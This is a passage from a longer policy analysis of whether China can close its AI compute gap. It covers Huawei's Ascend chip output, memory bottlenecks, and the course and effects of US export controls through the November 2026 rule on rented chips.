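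Assumption 3 concerns control of the supply. According to ChinaTalk, American-designed chips provided about 68 percent of the compute that China used at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress expects their share to be about 65 percent at the end of 2027. These chips are scarce enough in China that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, sold there for $2.8 million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

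Washington has only partial control over the American chips China depends on. More than half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count reached Chinese users through smuggling or rental, despite the restrictions on sales. Washington can try to cut off the rented compute, but it cannot take back the chips already in China. Half of the compute inside the country also came from Chinese-designed chips.

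## How many AI chips China can make itself

Many of the Chinese-designed chips already in use contain foreign parts. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC in violation of export controls. Those stocks are running out, so Huawei's production increasingly depends on Chinese factories.

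### Density, yield and memory

SMIC cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 224 million. Other things being equal, a chip with twice as many transistors can do about twice as much arithmetic. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, SMIC's next process will probably increase density by only 20 percent, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

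SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes than TSMC does. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives reported yields, meaning the share of dies that work, of under 50 percent for SMIC and 90 percent for TSMC on comparable processes. Yield falls exponentially as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of phone-chip dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, but only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would with the same density of defects. This is probably why Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the newer Ascend 950, which would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent in the example. Huawei gave up some speed in exchange, as the 950 is slower on paper than the 910C.

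The tightest limit on China's AI chip production is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that China stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in December 2024, after the US announced export controls but before it enforced them. Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 China could make enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs but enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests that Chinese officials also saw memory as the main limit.

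### Linking more chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by joining more of them into one system. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 and its new SuperPoD links up to 8,192. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems and says its largest clusters can hold a million processors.

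Huawei's large systems are harder to use than their size suggests. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with the others at full speed. Huawei cannot connect thousands of chips this way, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in a SuperPoD. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so the system performs well only if software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, but notes that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to judge them.

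Linking chips helps a laboratory make use of many weak ones, but it uses up the national supply quickly. Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would fill only about 180 full-size SuperPoDs.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year. Memory is the bottleneck, so Epoch based the estimate on how many chips Huawei could make with the memory available from each source.

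| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

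Both versions of the 950 count as about half an H100 each, and the 910C as nearly 0.8, so the average Ascend chip made in 2026 is worth about 0.6 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips, mostly of its two newest generations. They average 3.9 H100e each, for a total of 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about 15 percent of the computing power of the average Nvidia chip, so its total computing power is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share rises to only 6 percent. Huawei's entire output for the year would not be enough to fill SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre.

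The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled memory. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. But the smuggled memory estimated for 2026 accounts for only about 5 percent of the chips. The largest item, 750,000 950PRs, is Huawei's reported production plan, so missing that target would affect the total more than an error in the smuggling estimate.

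Patel and colleagues had forecast a year earlier that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Their figure for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use that slower memory. These chips, the 950PRs, are meant for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Forecasts based on the supply of one scarce part can be too low when manufacturers can use a substitute.

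### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would produce close to 100 million. The gap would halve from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, the memory ratio falls to 11, but the ratio of computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, so more memory alone would do less to help Huawei catch up.

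The 1 percent share for 2028 is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, because it leaves out both smuggled memory and chips that avoid HBM, such as the 950PR, which supplies more than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei has since announced another PR chip, the 960PR, for the third quarter of 2027. If the 960PR also avoids HBM, Huawei could make considerably more computing power than projected.

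In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China's capacity for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s a year, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its own supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

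Huawei's longer-term plan for increasing transistor density is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of transistors. Huawei has already used it in a phone chip, reportedly increasing density by 54 percent. Large AI chips are harder to make this way because both layers must work and the chips produce much more heat. The first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack layers made with a denser process.

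Huawei has also moved up the launch of its Ascend 960DT chip. It said on 17 September that the chip would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each generation is meant to have about twice the computing power of the last, but the total computing power Huawei produces will not double if each new chip also needs twice as much scarce memory. Huawei's chairman did not explain how the company would expand production, and Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent because of a component shortage.

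### The case for a faster catch-up

In *Innovation under Pressure*, an article in *American Affairs*, Triolo (2026) argues that American controls have failed because they created customers for Chinese toolmakers. Before 2022, Chinese chip factories preferred foreign machines because they were better. Once the factories could no longer rely on American suppliers, they had to use Chinese machines and help improve them. Triolo expects that by 2028 new Chinese factories will be able to run with half their tools made in China, and thinks experience from memory-chip factories will carry over to making processors. This challenges Feith's view that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance even without the controls, because although Beijing may have wanted it, Chinese chipmakers were reluctant to buy Chinese tools.

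The case is stronger for tools than for the number of finished AI chips. Triolo cites an upper limit of 3 million AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. That calculation is unreliable, because Triolo gives 100,000 wafers as a monthly capacity and elsewhere reports fewer than 10 good Ascend dies per wafer. Even 3 million chips with the average speed of Huawei's 2026 output would provide only 1.8 million H100e, or under 8 percent of Nvidia's total.

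Extra capacity to make processors also matters little while memory is short. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, far below Triolo's figure, which includes other companies' factories. But they calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies.

Memory forecasts therefore matter more, and Triolo distrusts some of the evidence behind them. Epoch AI's estimates of CXMT's growth come from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' report. Triolo says the firm has an interest in showing that controls work and tends to play down Chinese capabilities. If its estimates are too low, Epoch AI's projections will be too. But he also warns that forecasts of Chinese HBM for 2026 and 2027 are often too high, because forecasters confuse factory capacity with memory stacks that customers can use.

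A domestic EUV machine would change the outlook more than anything else. In Triolo's best case, presented as speculative, Huawei's network of companies could use one to make small numbers of more advanced chips in 2027. The other scenarios are pilot production around 2030, or nothing usable until later. A machine that produces the right light would still need precise mirrors, suitable chemicals and equipment for making the masks that carry the circuit pattern. Triolo relies heavily on unnamed industry insiders, which is understandable in such a secretive field but makes the more hopeful dates hard to check.

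The Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, on 30 November 2026 are less optimistic than Triolo. Xiang Ligang expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time, partly because large training clusters are expensive, and says advanced lithography is still a bottleneck. Ma Jihua sees domestic chips gaining ground in inference. The newspaper also puts SMIC's total capacity at 1.12 million wafers a month, but that figure includes ordinary chips and is measured in eight-inch wafers. Triolo's figure of 70,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC would equal about 160,000 eight-inch wafers.

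Some Chinese comparisons of individual chips rate Chinese chips more highly. TrendForce cites a Chinese research view that the 950PR ranks between Nvidia's H100 and H200. That comparison may use the 950's speed on 4-bit numbers, which matches the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, the 950 is only half as fast as the H100.

### A large share of a small market

Chinese suppliers already dominate open sales of AI chips in China. Nvidia's share of the market fell from about 90 percent before the controls to 50 percent in May 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive put its share at zero, Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by at least 60 percent in 2026.

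A forecast that domestic suppliers will take nearly all of the Chinese market is weak evidence of when China will catch up in computing power. It is compatible with Huawei producing less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia. If a rule removes the largest seller from a market, the remaining sellers' share rises even if they make no more chips. Huawei and its Chinese competitors could supply every chip sold openly in China and still leave most demand unmet. Some of the demand they can't meet goes to rented and smuggled chips. The Information traced about 240,000 Nvidia chips imported since 2023 to one network of companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Alice Huang Network's Nvidia Chip Imports May Be Just The Tip*.

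### Training on Chinese chips

Whether Chinese chips can train a frontier model depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens while thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. Post-training refines the resulting model, often by generating and scoring answers. This work is closer to inference and suits Huawei's chips better.

When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had been used for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Huawei did not specify which stage. Cunningham estimates that the roughly 16,000 Ascend chips allocated to DeepSeek could have served its users and handled much of the post-training, but finds no evidence that they were used for pre-training.

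DeepSeek V4's files suggest that it was trained on Nvidia chips. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers in an order that depends on the chip's layout, and some of these numbers survive in the finished model. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that Will DePue used an Nvidia B300 to reproduce 445 of 469 selected rows in V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. The result for the larger V4-Pro is less certain, since a specially configured AMD chip could leave the same pattern. DeepSeek could also have generated the random numbers on one kind of chip and trained the model on another, though that seems unlikely. Jing Yang of The Information told NDTV Profit that V4 was trained on Blackwell chips.

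In a later experiment, a Huawei-led team, separate from DeepSeek, claims to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model using about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This is good evidence that Ascend chips can post-train a very large model, but DeepSeek had already done the pre-training.

Reports on whether DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips changed during the autumn. In September, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to serve users and had no plans to train on them. On 3 November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that V5 would use Ascend for training, and 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) specifies pre-training. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026)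 describes a plan to train on the chips in 2027. Later in November, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times said DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend. Some accounts may refer to early experiments and others to the main run, but all rely on unnamed sources.

DeepSeek seems serious about switching to domestic chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on them was a priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that the company is helping to design future Ascend chips. However, DeepSeek also tried to switch in 2025, encouraged by Chinese regulators according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model*, and had to return to Nvidia. A finished V5 pre-trained on Huawei's chips would be much stronger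 evidence than the plans.

China will probably have enough chips to develop a few models like Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run of such a model in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s. That run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop the model, so a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 950DTs for much of a year. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be enough for three to six such projects if none were used to serve customers. DeepSeek's planned data centre alone would take half of them.

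### How long allied control of the supply may last

For a policy of denying China chips, assumption 3 will probably hold until at least 2028. Huawei could make twice as many chips as Epoch AI expects and still be far behind Nvidia. 2030 is much less certain, because by then Chinese memory production could have grown many times over and a domestic EUV machine might be in early use.

American allies also affect how long the assumption holds. Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could still buy leading Japanese equipment for a critical step in making HBM. Epoch AI found that most of the machines Huawei needs for LogicFolding are also outside the export controls. Closing these gaps would slow Chinese production, but if Triolo is right, it would also bring Chinese toolmakers more customers.

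On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei can make chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s in 2026 using memory from Chinese suppliers. That is six times the capacity of its Horinger data centre in August. Foreign suppliers cannot stop this production by refusing to sell finished chips or high-bandwidth memory, so an agreement to cap China's total stock of chips would depend on Beijing letting inspectors into the factories.

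## What happened when the chip rules changed

Washington has tightened its chip controls several times since 2022 and loosened them at least twice. These changes give some evidence of what Chinese officials and companies would do with more or less computing power, which chip counts do not show. The evidence is limited because nobody can observe how China would have behaved under the old rules, and the AI industry was changing quickly for other reasons.

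| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Restricts the fastest AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | US | Adds slower chips, more machines and Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | US | Restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| April 2025 | US | Blocks Nvidia's H20, then reverses this in the summer |
| August 2025 | China | Warns companies against buying the H20 |
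| November 2025 | China | Bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres |
| January 2026 | US | Allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| May 2026 | China | Bans imports of some Nvidia chips |
| November 2026 | US | Restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad |

### The first controls and the ways around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes the official reasons, which were mainly military but included human rights abuses. BIS left Chinese factories that made older chips largely alone.

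The 2022 controls defined a restricted chip partly by how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links but almost the same arithmetic speed, and sold them legally for about a year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023, BIS replaced link speed with a measure of computing power relative to chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The new test covered the A800, the H800 and some weaker chips. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20.

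BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries in 2023, to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) presented the changes as a more effective way to slow China's military modernisation. But Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance had become a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

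The same thing happened with memory. BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024), and Samsung made large shipments before they took effect.

Each time the rules changed, Chinese demand moved to whatever they still allowed, as it does when companies want more computing power than they can get. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere. ByteDance also has users around the world and would have rented some computing power abroad anyway. The controls are a better explanation than either of these for why Chinese companies trained models in Malaysia when China has so much spare electricity.

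### Losing the H20, then refusing it

In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20 too. The few months before it reversed this decision are a fairly good test of what buyers do when they can no longer buy a chip legally. Epoch AI's estimates allow for more smuggling in those months, but this is an assumption in the model. Smuggling would probably have risen even without the ban, because Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips were becoming available at the time.

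In May 2025, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, because it presumed that the chips fell under US rules, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The warning probably mattered little inside China, but it gave Chinese companies with foreign business a reason to hesitate.

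After Washington let sales of the H20 resume, Beijing discouraged them. In August 2025 it warned AI companies to avoid the chip over security and quality concerns, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The warning came within days of news that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Officials had encouraged DeepSeek to try, so they probably knew that domestic hardware could not yet replace Nvidia's for training.

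On 5 November 2025, days after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, interprets the order as a sign of confidence in Chinese chipmakers. The order could equally reflect doubt, since it guarantees customers to chipmakers that might not win them otherwise.

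### The H200 offer

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications.

The rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS set the limit at 21,000, well below the TPP of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also set a limit on memory speed.

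Exporters also had to meet several conditions:

- The computing power of the chips sold to China could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to American customers in the same model of chip.
- Exports could not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- Buyers could not be military users. They had to screen their own customers, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely.

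The licence also barred buyers that rented out the chips from passing on model weights trained on the chips to users it did not name, unless BIS agreed. Read literally, this condition would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model.

The US government also wanted a quarter of the revenue. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on the chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they had to enter the United States for testing, so the tariff worked as an export fee.

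CFR estimated that the cap would allow about 1 million H200s, half the number that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. Those chips would add 250 percent to the computing power China could install in 2026 from domestic chips alone. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives a similar figure, and argues that nobody could reliably keep the chips from military users. The 250 percent figure now looks too high, because it implies that Chinese factories would make only about 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026, whereas Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei alone. Even on Epoch AI's figures, a million H200s would have more than doubled the new supply.

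Most of this supply never arrived. Semafor reported that China banned imports of some Nvidia chips in May 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes Beijing as blocking H200s at the border. According to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, officials withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China, although it holds some export licences.

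### Why Beijing might turn down chips

Beijing's refusal of the H200s is stronger evidence than any document that it puts an independent chip industry ahead of the fastest possible progress in AI. Publishing a plan requires little sacrifice, but turning down the 600,000 H200s meant giving up about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. Chinese companies had ordered H200s in large numbers, so the refusal was the government's choice, and a government that wanted the best model as soon as possible would have let the chips in.

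Beijing may instead have been bargaining, as McGuire argued about the H20, but it also blocked the far better H200 when Washington later offered it. Officials could still have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or for the looser controls on high-bandwidth memory they had requested in trade talks, but that would have meant giving up a large, certain gain for an uncertain one while Chinese laboratories were short of chips.

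Security fears are more plausible. The H200 rule sends each shipment through an American laboratory and gives Washington the names of remote users. Bills in Congress would go further and have the Commerce Department track exported chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). These measures would not reassure a Chinese official who suspected that Nvidia's chips could report their location or be shut down remotely. But Beijing did not stop Chinese companies from training on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, where the United States could interfere with the chips more easily.

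Protecting domestic chipmakers explains both decisions. Keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei and its competitors the home market, while renting chips abroad let the leading laboratories keep training on Nvidia's hardware. If this was the policy, Beijing gave up less by refusing the chips than their number suggests, and the refusal does not show that it is indifferent to frontier models. When Washington restricted rented chips in November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls. The ministry would have had less reason to object if officials only wanted Chinese companies to stop using American hardware.

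The new rule also allows a better test of Beijing's commitment to self-reliance, provided Nvidia resumes shipments of H200s. If Beijing still keeps the chips out once Chinese laboratories can no longer rent equivalent ones, it will be sacrificing much more for self-reliance. If it lets them in, that would suggest that its earlier refusals depended on the laboratories having another source.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

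Chinese companies could legally, or apparently legally, use Nvidia's best chips outside China by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or renting them from someone else.

The first depended on confusion over an American rule. BIS had required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere since November 2023. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that system. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, insisted that the older requirement had never lapsed. By then hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad, according to an industry source quoted in The Next Web's *US moves to close the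 loophole*. BIS let data centres keep using these chips.

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule restricting the remote rental of advanced AI chips, and it took effect three days later. BIS's announcement in *News and Updates* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

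The rule restricts rented computing power by controlling the chips that provide it. Under the main test, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes.

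The threshold of 12 million TPP equals the combined rating of about 750 H100s or 300 Blackwell B200s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan was roughly 50 times as large. At half their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and five months to match the estimated training compute of Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Computing power at the threshold is therefore enough for small experiments and for adapting existing models, but not for training a new flagship model competitively.

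Several provisions are meant to stop companies from splitting up or disguising a large contract. Data centres that share work count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train or supply models for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use.

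The rule also applies to chips already installed. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission, even if someone else imported them, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Foreign data centres owned by American companies are not exempt. Those already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide these applications case by case.

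One exception lets data centres provide Chinese companies with computing power used only to rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier files a report. This could help a company like ByteDance run TikTok's feed, but the exception doesn't cover systems that generate anything new.

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever uses them. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they receive. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement, with exceptions for approved organisations. BIS also made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, as Huawei once did at TSMC. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

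It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to do all this. It previously advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. A bill to give it that authority has passed the House but has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether existing law is enough. A successful legal challenge could remove part of the rule. In the meantime, foreign operators that want Nvidia's next chips have good reason to comply. BIS could also act against uncooperative countries, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions import restrictions and trade blacklisting as possible measures.

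### The first three weeks

Suppliers and lenders reacted faster than Chinese developers could. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Some distributors went beyond the rule. They will no longer sell to anyone who rents any amount of computing power to Chinese companies, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

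Lenders paused a US$480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would have used in Malaysia. Bankers at all five lenders considering the deal had discussed staying out (The Straits Times, *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*). Following US chip curbs, the data-centre owner DayOne is ending contracts for 18 megawatts with a subsidiary of Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips to China (The Straits Times, *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*).

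The lasting effect may be smaller than these reactions suggest. Nobody yet knows how BIS will handle licence applications, so waiting is the safe choice for a bank. Washington had also put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November, and Nvidia was under scrutiny for its dealings with the company, so some of the caution would have followed even without the rule on renting.

Moonshot's cancelled lease is easier to attribute to the rule. The company had agreed to pay $150 million for access to Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia and walked away after the announcement, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had accepted a down payment of about 50 percent, when 15 percent is typical, so it clearly wanted the chips. Moonshot has also discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, where the rule also applies.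 That would be about 25 times the threshold.

A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could become twelve or more if the company lost all its computing power abroad. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of early in the year. Tencent warned that its next Hunyuan model could take longer, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Companies have some incentive to blame Washington for delays, but a listed company that forecasts delays also risks a fall in its share price.

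The late release of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is much weaker evidence. Z.ai planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain why a model due that month was still in training. One of Reuters' sources attributes the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation (training on their models' answers). The same source says the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, which would lengthen a delay that had already begun. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one.

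In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan says that blocking distillation hurts post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models, while losing rented chips hurts the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. If he is right, the November rule should mainly affect the flagship models of 2027.

The computing shortage also began before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing K3 in July. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that a lack of computing capacity had helped slow their research repeatedly over the past year. Some delays after November would therefore have happened without the rule, so simply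 comparing release dates before and after that month would overstate the rule's effect.

The largest effect may be on chips that Chinese companies had not yet rented. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power available to them abroad to rise from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Huawei would have to triple its output in 2027 to replace that growth. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, an investment bank, expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cope best with the loss because they invested early in Chinese data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals. Some Chinese companies are looking to use foreign data centres through local firms with no obvious link to China, but large clusters are hard to get that way.

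### Slower models and faster self-reliance

Critics say the controls backfire by pushing China to build its own chips, but some versions of this argument are weak. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, points out that Washington blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025 and that about six months later the company released GLM-4.5, a strong model that runs on eight H20s. But H20s are American chips, and eight of them could not have trained the model. Z.ai's success also doesn't show what it would have achieved with more of these chips.

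A better argument is that companies will use and improve Chinese chips when they can no longer count on American supply. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which it had little reason to do while it could rent Blackwells. DeepSeek is already helping to design Huawei's chips. Engineers who train large models on Huawei's Ascend chips will find faults and write software that others can use later. Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, so it can afford to act on what they learn.

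CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* extends the argument to other countries, warning that limiting chip sales to Malaysia and India, for example, could lead them to adopt Chinese technology and open models. The new licences for five countries create a similar risk, although Huawei can export few chips while demand in China exceeds its output.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had already decided to become self-reliant. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the USCC, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders intend to steal the technology, build it, or both. Beijing's refusals support this view. If American restrictions were the main reason for the push for self-reliance, offering the H20 and then the H200 should have weakened it, but Beijing responded by restricting Nvidia further. Beijing's refusal to allow the sales also seems to weaken Nvidia's argument that they would keep China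 dependent on American technology.

But Washington made the offers after it had already cut off supply several times, and a government that has been through this may keep building its own industry whatever Washington offers later. Although the refusals show that easing the controls did not undo the push for self-reliance, they cannot tell us how strong that push would have been if the controls had never existed. Triolo's evidence that Chinese factories avoided domestic tools until 2022 suggests that it would have been weaker.

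The two effects also work at different speeds. Losing rented chips reduces computing power within months. Gaining customers does little to raise Chinese chip production at first, because the chipmakers already sell everything they can make. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, Ho says, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The benefit to China comes later, through better software, more experienced toolmakers and new factories.

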